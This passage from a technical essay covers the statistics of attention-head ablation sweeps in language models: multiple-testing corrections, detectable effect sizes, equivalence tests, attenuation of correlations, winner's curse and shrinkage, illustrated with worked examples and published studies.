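The standard proofs for Benjamini–Hochberg cover independent tests and some forms of positive correlation. Benjamini and Yekutieli later published a version for any correlation, which divides q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For 144 heads the sum is about 5.6, so a q of 5% becomes 0.9%, and the procedure may miss many real effects.

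Correlation between errors also makes any single count less reliable. Suppose 144 heads have no effect and every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5. The expected number of heads beyond ±1.96 is still seven, but the standard deviation of the count rises from 2.6 to about 12. More than half of sweeps would show three heads or fewer, and about one in 20 would show more than 30. A reader who knows only that seven false positives are expected would mistake a count of 30 for convincing evidence of real effects.

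The sign-flipping check from the previous section can also give a cutoff that accounts for the correlation between heads. The researcher records the largest absolute ratio among all heads in each flip and uses the 95th percentile of these maxima as the cutoff. It is usually a little lower than Bonferroni's because correlated heads give fewer separate chances of an extreme result. After counting the heads that pass, the researcher can repeat the calculation on the rest, as in Holm's method.

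None of this protects against the wrong zero: the 591 discoveries in Saha Roy's placebo had all passed a correction for multiple tests.

### Estimating the share of heads with an effect

A count of significant heads leaves out every head whose effect is real but too small to detect individually. Two estimates of how many heads have an effect use data from all the heads together, but they can't be used to identify which heads those are.

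The first uses the large p-values. Ineffective heads have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so half of them should lie above 0.5, while heads with strong effects hardly ever land there. The estimated share of true nulls, meaning heads with no effect, is therefore

π₀ = (number of p-values above 0.5) / (0.5 × m).

If 40 of 144 p-values exceed 0.5, the estimated share of heads with no effect, π₀, is 40/72, or 56%, which leaves about 64 heads with an effect. Weak effects also produce large p-values, so this estimate of π₀ tends to be too high, and 64 is better treated as a minimum. It may not be a reliable minimum when errors are correlated, because one unusual sample of documents can shift many p-values together.

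The second estimate asks how widely the true effects vary. Noise adds to the spread of measured effects, so subtracting the noise leaves the signal variance:

τ² = (variance of the measured effects across heads) − (mean of SE(h)²).

Suppose the measured effects have a standard deviation of 0.06 nats across heads, and each has a standard error of 0.05 nats. The variance of the true effects is then about 0.0036 − 0.0025 = 0.0011, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.033 nats. The heads as a group may differ measurably even if no single head's effect is significant.

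Correlated errors make this formula's estimate too low. An error that raises every head's effect by the same amount adds to every standard error but not to the variance across heads, so the formula subtracts too much. With a correlation of 0.5 in the example, noise contributes only 0.00125 to the variance, and the true standard deviation would be about 0.048 nats. The right amount to subtract can be computed from the bootstrap table E in the section on standard errors. It is the variance across heads of the difference between each head's resampled effect and its measured effect, computed within each row and averaged over the rows. The small-sample factor G/(G − 1) applies here too.

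Alternatively, the average of d̄(h)² − SE(h)² over all heads estimates the mean squared true effect without bias, whatever the correlation. It measures distance from zero instead of distance from the average head, so it also includes any effect that all heads share. Either estimate can depend almost entirely on a few heads with large effects. To learn about the remaining heads, the researcher should identify those few on one half of the data and compute the variance of the rest on the other half. Dropping the largest measured effects from the same data would also remove some noise and make the remaining effects look less variable than they are.

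### Eight of 96 heads

The belief that most heads are dispensable comes largely from one count. Michel and colleagues zeroed the heads of an English-to-French translation model one at a time and recorded the change in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on the word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. The intact model scored 36.05. The published table covers 96 of the model's 288 heads, the self-attention heads in the encoder, which reads the source sentence. Removing a head changed the score at p < 0.01 for eight of the 96, and for four of those eight the score rose.

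If no head had an effect, about one of 96 would reach p < 0.01, or about two if the test was one-sided in whichever direction the score had moved. Eight did, which is clearly more, so at least some of these heads very probably matter. It is less clear how many would remain significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. For all eight to pass Benjamini–Hochberg at 5%, the eighth p-value would have to be below 0.0042 (8/96 × 0.05). No head could have passed Holm's first step, whatever its effect, because the first cutoff for 96 heads is 0.0005 and p-values from the test's 1,000 bootstrap resamples cannot properly go below 0.001.

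For the other 88 heads, "not significant" means little more than "under 0.2 BLEU". The eight significant changes are presumably the four largest drops in the table (0.53, 0.33, 0.31 and 0.31 BLEU) and the four largest rises (0.24, 0.21, 0.20 and 0.15). For a rise of 0.15 to reach p < 0.01, its standard error can't be much more than 0.06. If the other heads had similar standard errors, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 0.2 BLEU, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. None of the other 88 changes is larger than 0.19.

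Of the 88 removals, 67 raised the score, 18 lowered it and three left it unchanged to two decimals. The average change was +0.037 BLEU. A rise on removal is a negative effect, so the average head in this group appears to lower the score slightly. The 88 changes have a standard deviation of 0.064. If they were independent, their mean would have a standard error of 0.064/√88, or 0.007, and would be more than five standard errors from zero.

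They are not independent, however. Every change subtracts the same baseline score on the same sentences. If the intact model happened to choose the worse of two nearly equal translations for some of them, almost any disturbance could tip those choices the other way and raise BLEU, no matter which head the researchers removed. With a correlation of ρ between the errors of any two heads and a standard error of 0.06 each, the mean has a standard error of

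0.06 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/88).

A correlation of only 0.1 between the heads' errors gives a standard error of 0.020, which puts the average 1.9 standard errors from zero. A correlation of 0.2 gives 0.027, or 1.3 standard errors. So a modest shared error could explain the whole average. A small collective effect is also possible, for instance if removing almost any head makes translations slightly longer in a way that BLEU rewards. Resampling the sentences, with one draw for all heads, would give a proper standard error for the average. Michel and colleagues ran the sweep on a second test set, of Reddit comments, and the two sets of changes had a correlation above 0.5. But a correlation ignores any shift common to all heads, so it can't show whether the average reflects shared error or a real effect.

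The average effect of removing one head poorly predicts the effect of removing many together. If the individual changes added up, deleting all 88 heads would raise BLEU by 3.2 points. Michel and colleagues pruned heads starting with those that scored lowest on a gradient-based measure of importance. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads without a noticeable drop in performance, and a version of the language model BERT could lose 40%. Beyond that, performance fell sharply. Pruning only the encoder's self-attention to a fifth of its heads reduced BLEU to around 30, about six points below the intact model. The remaining heads may be able to compensate for one missing head but not for many.

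How many heads could be pruned depended on the task and the type of attention. BERT tolerated losing up to 60% of its heads on a film-review task, but removing more than 60% of the heads that connect the translation model's encoder to its decoder severely damaged its performance. Michel later concluded that multiple heads are still better than one in general.

The paper by Michel and colleagues is also known for the claim that some layers work with a single head. One published review objected that the best head for each layer was chosen on the same test set used for scoring. No reviewer raised the number of tests or the size of effect that the sweep could have missed. The published version adds a check that chooses the head on one test set and scores it on another, and the result was worse in 16 of the translation model's 18 attention layers. In the decoder's self-attention, keeping one head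 per layer changed BLEU by an average of +0.11 with the original procedure and −0.18 with the check. The test sets also differ, so selection may not explain the whole gap.

The survey by Kadem and Zheng still reports that most heads contributed minimally. Some later researchers have focused on heads that seem harmful. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) ablated between 31% and 40% of the heads in several sizes of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to improve its image representations. The paper calls these heads detrimental, but they were chosen as a set, and some may have no detectable effect when removed alone.

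### How the count grows with the sample

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. At the 5% level, an estimate has to lie 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true effect, and 80% of them exceed a point 0.84 standard errors below it, so the true effect must be at least

(1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE.

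A Bonferroni correction over 144 heads raises the cutoff from 1.96 to 3.58 and the total to 4.4. For 1,600 heads, the total is 5.0. Effects need to be only about 13% larger to be detected in a model with eleven times as many heads, because the cutoff rises slowly as the number of heads grows.

Sample size affects the count much more. In the following hypothetical model, differences vary across independent inputs with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. All 144 heads have a real effect, and these effects are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. The counts are approximate averages over repeated sweeps.

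| | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error (nats) | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| Minimum detectable effect, one test | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.014 |
| Minimum detectable effect, Bonferroni | 0.22 | 0.070 | 0.022 |
| Heads with p < 0.05, uncorrected | 24 | 80 | 122 |
| Heads passing Benjamini–Hochberg | 3 | 72 | 121 |
| Heads passing Bonferroni | 2 | 40 | 104 |
| Estimated share of true nulls | 73% | 32% | 11% |

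Two researchers could apply Benjamini–Hochberg correctly to the same model and report that 2% and 84% of the heads have an effect, because the result depends on the number of inputs. The estimated share of heads with no effect (the true nulls) also depends on the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, the estimate is almost three quarters, although the true share is zero.

The estimated signal variance, by contrast, has an expected value of 0.05² at every sample size. If the heads' errors are independent, 100 inputs would typically put the standard deviation of the true effects between about 0.044 and 0.056 nats, though the same data identify only two or three heads. A small sweep can therefore be informative about the bulk of heads as a group while revealing almost nothing about particular heads.

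Huang measured effects both above and below these limits. With a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, 100 inputs would be more than enough to detect the top five heads' effect of 0.412 nats, even after correction. Detecting a head with an effect of 0.029 nats, the size measured for the random sets, would take about 2,300 independent inputs in a single test and 5,800 with a Bonferroni correction.

### Showing that an effect is negligible

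No sample size turns a non-significant result into evidence that a head does nothing. For that, the researcher needs an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the effect is large enough to matter and looks for evidence against it:

1. Before seeing the results, choose a bound Δ, the smallest effect that would matter for the purpose at hand.
2. Test whether the effect is below +Δ, and separately whether it is above −Δ, each at the 5% level.
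3. Call the effect negligible only if both tests succeed. This happens exactly when the 90% interval, d̄(h) ± 1.645 × SE(h), lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ.

The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test looks in one direction. Together with the ordinary test against zero, the procedure separates cases that a list of significant heads would run together. With Δ = 0.05 nats:

| Effect | Standard error | 90% interval | Differs from zero at 5%? | Negligible? |
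|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.167 to 0.233 | yes | no |
| 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.013 to 0.027 | yes | yes |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.023 to 0.043 | no | yes |
| 0.03 | 0.04 | −0.036 to 0.096 | no | undecided |

The 410-million-parameter model in *Start Making Sense(s)* resembles the second row, with a clearly detectable difference of only 0.001. On another outcome measure, the estimate was seven times as large but only marginally significant, because its standard error was 0.004. Ranking the two results by p-value would put the smaller effect first.

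Showing that effects are negligible takes more data than many sweeps have. If a head has no effect, the test has an 80% chance of showing that its effect is negligible only when Δ is at least 2.9 standard errors. With a standard deviation of 0.5 nats and a Δ of 0.05 nats, that takes about 860 independent inputs. Declaring a whole list of heads negligible requires one test per head, and a Bonferroni correction over 144 heads raises the number of inputs needed to about 2,200.

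*Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of which steps matter in a model's written reasoning, shows how weak the evidence can be without such a test. The intact model, which has 1,920 heads, solved 64.1% of a set of mathematics problems (95% interval 56.0% to 72.1%). Ablating 128 heads made no significant difference. But if the ablated model's accuracy was about as uncertain, and comparing the two models problem by problem did little to narrow the interval for the difference, that interval would extend roughly 11 points either way, so a ten-point loss could have gone unnoticed. Ablating 512 heads that focus on a few earlier sentences reduced accuracy to 28%, while ablating 512 control heads reduced it to 37%.

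The bound Δ can affect a count far more than the choice between Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg. *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (Ha, Anik and colleagues, 2026) is an example, although it counts changes in attention during training, not ablation effects. The paper studies models that generate 16-frame videos and scores each head by how narrowly it concentrates its attention on particular frames, from 0 for evenly spread to nearly 1 for a single frame. It counts a head if the score showed a significant change of trend after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction and rose by more than 0.1 over training.

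| Training run | Heads | Significant | Significant and rise above 0.1 | Same, with correction for any correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760M, run A | 448 | 232 | 16 | 12 |
| 760M, run B | 448 | 226 | 23 | 14 |
| 1.03B, run A | 588 | 369 | 75 | 33 |
| 1.03B, run B | 588 | 496 | 26 | 20 |

The significance rule alone kept 50% to 84% of the heads, and adding the size rule reduced this to between 4% and 13%. Ha and colleagues attribute the low final share to the size threshold, not the correction for multiple tests. They also warn that their p-values are probably too small, because the simulated trajectories used for comparison ignored the uneven spacing of the checkpoints. The second and third columns of counts may therefore be inflated, but few heads would pass the size rule in any case.

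A count based on a size threshold can also be unstable. The two larger models differed only in their random seed, yet one had nearly three times as many heads in the census as the other. Many heads had risen by close to the threshold of 0.1, so small differences between runs changed whether they were counted. Ha and colleagues also tried thresholds of 0.05 and 0.2, and found a small group of heads each time, but the percentage varied. A sweep that reports a share of "important" heads should give the count at several thresholds.

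Ha and colleagues ablated ten of the selected heads together while generating 32 videos. They had predicted more distortion between frames, but distortion was slightly lower than in the intact model (0.0257 against 0.0285). Ablating ten random heads gave almost the same figure (0.0254). Both ablations reduced motion, and videos with less motion score better on this measure regardless of quality. They acknowledge that the experiment could not detect subtle damage, so it does not show whether the heads in the census affect video quality.

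## How near-zero heads distort results computed over all heads

Many results about attention heads are computed over all heads, such as the correlation between the heads' effects and some other property, the share of the total effect that a group of heads accounts for, or the percentage of heads that harm the model. These calculations treat every measured effect as the true effect. This introduces little error for heads with large effects, but for the many heads with effects near zero, much of the measured effect can be noise.

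To see how far off the results can be, suppose a model has 1,000 heads, and 900 of them (the empty heads) have a true effect of zero. The true effects of the other 100 follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.03 nats, so about half help and half hurt. A sweep measures every head with a standard error of 0.01 nats, and the errors are independent. The exact zeros are a simplification, but 900 true effects much smaller in magnitude than 0.01 nats would give nearly the same results. Geneticists use the same kind of model. For example, *Power estimation and sample size determination for replication studies* simulates 10,000 genetic variants, of which 90% have no effect and the rest have normally distributed effects.

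### Correlations shrink

The signal variance in the example is 0.1 × 0.03² = 0.00009, and noise adds 0.01² = 0.0001. Reliability is the share of the variance in measured effects that comes from true effects:

R = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance) = 0.00009 / 0.00019 = 0.47.

Suppose that heads with larger effects also attend more to the previous token, and that the true correlation over all 1,000 heads is 0.6. Noise weakens the correlation that a researcher observes, which statisticians call attenuation:

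observed correlation = true correlation × √(R_effect × R_property).

If the attention property has no measurement error, the observed correlation is 0.6 × √0.47, or 0.41. A researcher who knows the reliabilities can recover 0.6 by dividing the observed correlation by √0.47.

Split-half reliability is the usual way to estimate them. The researcher divides the documents at random into two halves, measures every head on each half, and correlates the two sets of effects. In the example, the expected correlation is 0.31, well below 0.47, because half the data doubles the noise variance. The Spearman–Brown formula converts the half-sample figure into the reliability of the full sample:

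R_full = 2 × r_half / (1 + r_half) = 0.62 / 1.31 = 0.47.

Skipping this step leads to overcorrection. Dividing 0.41 by √0.31 gives 0.74, well above the true value of 0.6.

The 100 real heads produce all of the 0.31. The rank correlation between the halves would be only about 0.14, because the order of the 900 empty heads is random. An ordinary split-half correlation can therefore be fairly high even when most heads have no measurable signal, so the rank correlation is worth computing as well. Huang's stability figure of 0.974 was a rank correlation, which a few strong heads could not have produced alone.

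### Removing one direction from each head

Basavaraj and Kumar report split-half reliabilities for an intervention much smaller than head ablation. At each position i, they take the head's weighted sum r_i and remove only the part that points in the same direction as the head's own value vector v_i:

z_i = r_i − (r_i · v̂_i) v̂_i,

where v̂_i is v_i scaled to length one. The rest of the head's output stays in place. They did this for one head at a time and recorded the change in the model's loss, using 64 documents of 128 tokens in each half.

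They wanted to know whether a head's geometry predicts the effect of ablating it. Their first statistic, self-cosine, is the average cosine between r_i and v_i, which is close to 1 when the two vectors point the same way. Vectors inside a model often point in similar directions anyway, so their second statistic, excess, is self-cosine minus the cosine between r_i and the value vector at a random earlier position. The table gives each statistic's correlation with the ablation effect, before and after correction for attenuation.

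| Model | Heads | Split-half reliability of effect | Self-cosine, raw | Self-cosine, adjusted | Excess, raw | Excess, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 0.80 | 0.462 | 0.519 | 0.279 | 0.313 |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 0.42 | 0.149 | 0.231 | 0.189 | 0.292 |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 0.53 | −0.025 | −0.034 | 0.249 | 0.342 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 0.67 | 0.187 | 0.232 | 0.249 | 0.307 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 0.63 | 0.003 | 0.003 | −0.124 | −0.158 |

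The two largest models had only 32 documents per half, yet their effects were more reliable than those of the smaller Pythia models. Self-cosine had a reliability above 0.99 in the first three models, so nearly all the noise was in the effects. These results don't show how reliable whole-head ablation would be in the same models, because removing a head changes far more than one direction.

The adjusted values are somewhat too high. Basavaraj and Kumar averaged both halves before computing the raw correlations but divided by reliabilities for a single half, without applying the Spearman–Brown correction. They disclose this and treat the adjusted values as diagnostics. Applying the correction raises the reliability in Pythia-160M from 0.42 to 0.59 and lowers its adjusted correlation for excess from 0.29 to 0.25. The same correlation falls from 0.34 to 0.30 in Pythia-410M, and GPT-2's adjusted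 correlation for self-cosine falls from 0.52 to 0.49. The attenuation formula is only approximate here because these are rank correlations.

Reliability also helps in judging a correlation near zero. In Pythia-410M, noise would reduce a true correlation of 0.3 to about 0.25. With 384 heads, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.05, so the observed −0.025 for self-cosine is good evidence against a true correlation as strong as 0.3. For Pythia-160M, the observed 0.149 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0 to 0.4.

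*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applied the same reasoning to whole models. It measured how much irrelevant text in a prompt changed each model's answers to individual questions, and found that these changes hardly correlated between models. On one benchmark, the lowest split-half correlation was 0.60, which gives a reliability of 0.75 after the Spearman–Brown correction. A true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still have measured at least 0.22, so noise could not explain the values near zero.

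An earlier run by Basavaraj and Kumar on Pythia-160M gave a raw correlation of +0.487 for excess, while the rerun gave +0.189. Between the runs they fixed the document length at 128 tokens and began averaging both halves, among other changes, but they did not test which change mattered. Measurement noise alone is unlikely to explain the difference. If the errors of the 144 heads are independent, noise at this level of reliability shifts a correlation by only about 0.05 between runs, although correlated errors could shift it more. The protocol changes probably affected the correlation more than the correction for attenuation, which moved the rerun's value by about 0.1.

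### Reliabilities near zero

Correcting for attenuation works worst when reliability is low, which is when researchers would most like to use it. Suppose a 144-head sweep has a true half-sample reliability of 0.05. The estimate has a standard error of about 0.08, so it will be negative in roughly a quarter of sweeps, and the correction will then require the square root of a negative number. If the estimate is 0.01, the correction turns an observed correlation of 0.2 into 1.4, which is impossible.

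*Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) documents the problem using two measures of how difficult images are for a classifier. Li and Ni trained the classifier with two random seeds and corrected the correlation between the measures separately for each of 100 image classes. The corrected correlation was above 1 in absolute value in 70 classes, and the largest was about 24,000.

They also prove that the correction has an infinite mean squared error, even when the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate seeds. The squared correction contains 1/R. If the estimated R can fall anywhere just above zero with roughly even density, values between 0.01 and 0.1 add about as much to the average of 1/R as values between 0.1 and 1. Each further factor of ten toward zero adds about the same amount again, so the average is infinite. Limiting the corrected correlation to the range from −1 to 1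 makes the error finite but still large. In a simulation with 50 units, a reliability of 0.2 and a true correlation of 0.4, the error was 0.52 with this limit and 0.12 with no correction.

Li and Ni recommend correcting a correlation only when both reliabilities pass a significance test, and dividing by upper confidence bounds on the reliabilities instead of the estimates. In the same simulation, this rule left the correlation uncorrected in 87% of runs with 50 units and 75% with 100, and was no more accurate than the raw correlation at either size. With 500 units, it reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which is closer to the sizes at which the rule didn't help, so a low-reliability sweep of its heads should report the raw correlation with the reliability.

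The attenuation formula also assumes that errors in the effect and errors in the property are independent. They may be correlated if the effect and the property are measured on the same documents. In another of Li and Ni's simulations, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors added 0.15 to the estimate. A researcher can avoid this by measuring the property on one half of the documents and the effect on the other. The divisor should then use the half-sample reliabilities.

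### Totals and signs

Adding up absolute effects gives the empty heads far too much weight. Van Zwet and Cator (2020) show in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* that the absolute value of an estimate is too large on average, and that the excess is largest when the true effect is zero. An empty head then has an average estimated absolute effect of √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard errors, which is 0.008 nats in the example. For a head with a true effect of 0.03 nats, the average excess is less than 0.00001 nats.

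The 900 empty heads therefore contribute about 7.2 nats to the summed absolute effect and the 100 real heads about 2.5, so 74% of the total comes from heads with no effect. It takes about 475 heads to reach 80% of this measured total, but only 50 to reach 80% of the true total. A researcher who had only the measured total would naturally conclude that the computation is spread over about half the model.

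Adding inputs reduces the empty heads' share only slowly. Four times as many would lower it from 74% to 60%, and a hundred times as many would still leave it at 23%. Squared effects are easier to correct, because SE(h)² can be subtracted from each one, but a few heads with large effects then dominate the sum.

Counting how many heads have positive or negative effects can be even more misleading. If all 100 real heads in the example helped, by 0.03 nats each, no head in the model would be harmful. But about 450 of the empty heads would have a negative measured effect by chance, so 45% of all heads would appear harmful. If the empty heads' true effects are exactly zero, more data would not lower that figure.

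The percentage may also differ greatly between sweeps, because a shared error can push most of the empty heads to the same side of zero. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the share of empty heads with negative measured effects would fall between 16% and 84% in about two-thirds of sweeps.

A quick check is to count the heads whose effects have the same sign in both halves of the data. Pure noise gives 50%, and the version of the example with 100 helpful heads gives about 55%. To support a claim about harmful heads, the researcher should count the heads whose effects are negative beyond the noise floor, after correcting for the number of heads tested.

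### The top of the ranking

In the original example, the largest measured effect among the 900 empty heads is typically 0.032 nats, or 3.2 standard errors above zero. That head would rank about 17th in the model, ahead of more than 80 real heads. The real heads near the top also rank there partly because noise raised their measured effects. The top 20 heads have an average measured effect of 0.045 nats and an average true effect of 0.038.

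Geneticists call this the winner's curse. They often test a million genetic variants for an association with a disease or trait, and the largest estimated effects usually shrink when another study measures them. Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, distinguish between bias from ranking many estimates and bias from keeping only those above a threshold. A top-20 list of heads has the ranking bias even if the researcher never tests for significance.

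Selecting heads on one half of the data and measuring them on the other removes the bias from the estimate, as in Huang's copying study. The cost is a poorer selection:

| Top 20 heads in the example | Selected on all the data | Selected on half the data |
|---|---|---|
| Empty heads among them | 2 | 6 |
| Mean effect in the data used to select | 0.045 | 0.049 |
| Mean true effect | 0.038 | 0.031 |

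On the other half, the heads in the last column would have an average measured effect of 0.031 nats, so the researcher gets an unbiased estimate for a weaker set of heads. The selected set also depends on the split, and Huang used only one.

Resampling can reduce this trade-off. *Power, false discovery rate and Winner's Curse in eQTL studies*, a study of genetic variants that alter gene activity, selects its top variants on the full dataset. It then draws 200 bootstrap samples and compares each variant's effect in the sample with its effect in the roughly 37% of the data left out of that sample. The average difference gives a correction. For a head sweep, the procedure should resample whole documents and repeat the ranking in every sample, because the ranking causes the bias.

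### A head in Gemma 4

The same caution applies to training runs. *Borrowed Geometry* trained a controller for a simulated cube-moving task, built around one frozen layer of Gemma 4 31B, and then zeroed single heads. The intact controller succeeded in 63.3% of 30 episodes. Zeroing the head of interest reduced this to 10.0%, and zeroing a control head reduced it to 46.7%. The losses were 53.3 and 16.7 points, a ratio of 3.2.

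That ratio is sensitive to small changes because its denominator is only five episodes. It would have been 5.3 if ablating the control head had lost three episodes, and 2.3 if it had lost seven. The control head also did less damage than most, ranking 23rd of the layer's 32 heads. The average drop from ablating a head was 25.9 points, about half the drop for the head of interest, which ranked fourth.

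The paper then repeated the comparison on controllers trained with five random seeds. The ratio averaged 1.82 and ranged from 1.17 to 3.20. The head of interest did more damage than the control every time, with a one-sided p-value of 0.039 (about 0.08 two-sided). The average includes the original run, which had the highest ratio. The other four runs average about 1.5, which is the better guide to what a new training run would show.

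### Shrinkage

Shrinkage pulls each estimate toward zero by an amount that depends on its noise. If the true effects follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², the best estimate of a head's true effect is

shrunken effect = d̄(h) × τ² / (τ² + SE(h)²).

van Zwet and Cator prove that when this distribution is correct, the overestimate of selected effects vanishes as the selection threshold rises. Without shrinkage it grows with the threshold.

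When all heads have the same standard error, the multiplier is the reliability, which is 0.47 in the example. Multiplying every effect by 0.47 leaves correlations, rankings and shares of a total unchanged. This multiplier also fits the example badly, because the true effects are mostly zero with a few large ones, which is far from a normal distribution. The table compares the multiplied effect with the average true effect of heads at each measured value.

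| Measured effect (nats) | Multiplied by 0.47 | Average true effect | Chance that the head is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 5% |
| 0.02 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 18% |
| 0.03 | 0.014 | 0.018 | 67% |
| 0.04 | 0.019 | 0.035 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 0.024 | 0.045 | over 99% |

Assuming that effects are normally distributed shrinks the largest estimates far too much and the small ones too little. *On Post-Selection Inference in A/B Tests* (2019) makes a similar point about online experiments, where a few new features have very large effects. When the distribution of effects is heavy-tailed, larger estimates should be shrunk less.

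Tweedie's formula avoids assuming a shape. It estimates the true effect as

d̄(h) + SE² × (slope of log f at d̄(h)),

where f is the density of measured effects over all heads. The slope is steep where estimates become rarer quickly, as they do just outside the bulk, and gentle in the sparse tail. The difficulty is estimating f in that tail, where Forde and colleagues expect the method to be weakest. A model with 144 heads has very few points there. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) adds that the standard version assumes independent estimates, which heads measured on the same documents don't provide.

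Other methods correct each estimate separately for having passed a threshold. These methods are widely used, but Forde and colleagues found that they tended to perform poorly. The methods ignore the other estimates, so they can't correct for ranking.

### Dropping heads below a threshold

Deleting every head below some cutoff before computing the result removes most of the empty heads that distort it, but also removes many real heads. In the example, a cutoff of 3 standard errors in either direction would keep about 34 real heads and two empty ones. It would drop the other 66 real heads, which account for about 40% of the true summed absolute effect.

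The heads that pass will look stronger than they are, and the inflation is worst for those with the smallest true effects:

| True effect (nats) | Chance of passing 3 standard errors | Average measured effect if it passes | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 0.034 | 3.4 times |
| 0.02 | 16% | 0.035 | 1.8 times |
| 0.03 | 50% | 0.038 | 1.3 times |
| 0.04 | 84% | 0.043 | 1.1 times |

Confidence intervals can also be unreliable. Van Zwet and Cator prove that when a study has less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect, the usual 95% interval for a significant result contains the true value less than 95% of the time.

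Dropping heads also changes correlations. Suppose the attention property rises linearly with the true effect, with the same scatter for every head. The observed correlation is 0.41 over all heads but about 0.92 among heads with measured effects more than 3 standard errors from zero, because those heads lie far apart at both ends of the line. If the researcher keeps only the positive effects, the correlation is about 0.65. The 0.92 happens to match the true correlation among the 100 heads with real effects, but the true correlation over all heads is 0.6.

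A fixed cutoff that ignores the standard error can also count many empty heads as critical, especially when a head needs to pass only one of several tests. *HydraHead* (2026), which gives different heads different types of attention, calls a head critical if ablating it changes a score by at least 0.01, and takes the union of results from five retrieval tests. In the constructed example, 0.01 nats is one standard error, so about 286 of the 900 empty heads would pass that cutoff in a single test, and about 766 would pass at least one of five independent tests. *HydraHead*'s scores have their own scale and noise, so its error rate may be much lower, but checking this requires the standard errors.

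### Weighting, and reporting both results

Weighting each head by its precision, 1/SE(h)², is gentler because it keeps every head, but it is safe only if the standard errors are unrelated to the effects. In the example, all the standard errors are equal, so weighting changes nothing. In a real sweep they differ, and heads that matter often have larger ones because they help a lot on some inputs and little on others. Suppose the 100 real heads each have an effect of 0.03 nats and a standard error of 0.03, while the empty heads keep their standard error of 0.01. The true average over all 1,000 heads is 0.003 nats. Precision weighting gives each real head a ninth of an empty head's weight, and the weighted average falls to about 0.0004 nats.

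The main options give very different results for the original example:

| Treatment of the measured effects | Share of summed absolute effect from empty heads | Correlation with the attention property |
|---|---|---|
| True effects | 0% | 0.60 |
| All heads, as measured | 74% | 0.41 |
| All heads, multiplied by 0.47 | 74% | 0.41 |
| All heads, shrunk according to the true distribution | 30% | 0.53 |
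| Only heads beyond 3 standard errors | 5% | 0.92 |

The fourth row is a best case because it relies on the true distribution, which no researcher knows. For most sweeps, the practical choice is to report both the result for all heads, along with the reliability, and the result for heads above the noise floor, along with the number of such heads. If the two results agree, the near-zero heads have little influence on the claim. If they differ as much as 0.41 and 0.92 do, the researcher should say which heads the claim is about.

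## What published sweeps show about the bulk of heads

Estimates of how many heads have a measurable effect vary widely across published sweeps. Michel and colleagues found significant changes for 8 of 96 heads, while Saha Roy found them for 61% of 1,600 heads after subtracting a placebo. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, sorted every head of four Llama 3 models by whether the model needed it, and the proportions changed greatly from task to task. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, measured how much single heads of GPT-2 small change its predictions, as a side check in a study of privacy. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MJev-Spatial*, defined a near-zero head in advance and found none that met the definition.

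| Study | Heads measured | Intervention | Metric | Inputs | Uncertainty reported | Share above a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michel and colleagues | Translation model, 96 of 288 | Zero | BLEU | One test set | p-value for each head | 8%, uncorrected |
| Huang | GPT-2 small, all 144 | Zero | Log-probability | 100 per half | Rank correlation between halves | Not counted |
| Bell | GPT-2 small, 60 of 144 | Ablation, replacement not given | KL | Not given | None | Not counted |
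| Nam and colleagues | Four Llama 3 models, 512 to 1,024 each | Fitted gates | Log-probability | One dataset per task | Agreement over ten runs | 26% to 53% facilitating |
| *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* | Llama-3.1-8B, all 1,024 | Zero | Accuracy | 100 questions | None for single heads | Not counted |
| Basavaraj and Kumar | GPT-2 and four Pythia models, 144 to 1,024 each | One direction removed | Loss | 32 or 64 documents per half | Split-half reliability | Not counted |
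| Saha Roy | Qwen3-14B, all 1,600 | Average, mostly estimated from gradients | Margin between letters | 100 traces | t-test for each head | 61% after placebo |
| *Borrowed Geometry* | Gemma 4 31B, 32 in one layer | Zero | Task success | 30 episodes | Spread across heads | Not counted |
| Qin and colleagues | Spatial model, 16 in one layer | Removed from the final score | Benchmark scores | Several benchmarks | None | All 16 failed a near-zero screen |

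Of these studies, only Michel and colleagues and Saha Roy tested each head against its own sampling variation. *ObserverBench* used a bootstrap bound for individual heads, but only for the 32 on its shortlist. The percentages in the last column are not comparable because each study uses a different floor. Michel and colleagues use a p-value of 0.01, Saha Roy uses a placebo, and Nam and colleagues use a score of 0.5 on their own scale.

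### Causal head gating

Nam and colleagues multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, just before the output projection. A gate of 0 is zero ablation, and a gate of 1 leaves the head intact. They freeze the model's weights and fit all the gates together to make the correct text as likely as possible, which raises the gates of heads that help and lowers the gates of heads that hurt.

If a head makes no difference, its gate could end up anywhere. The method therefore fits the gates twice from a shared starting point, with a weak pull toward 1 in one fit and toward 0 in the other. Each fit minimises

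−Σ log P(correct text) − λ Σ_h σ⁻¹(g_h),

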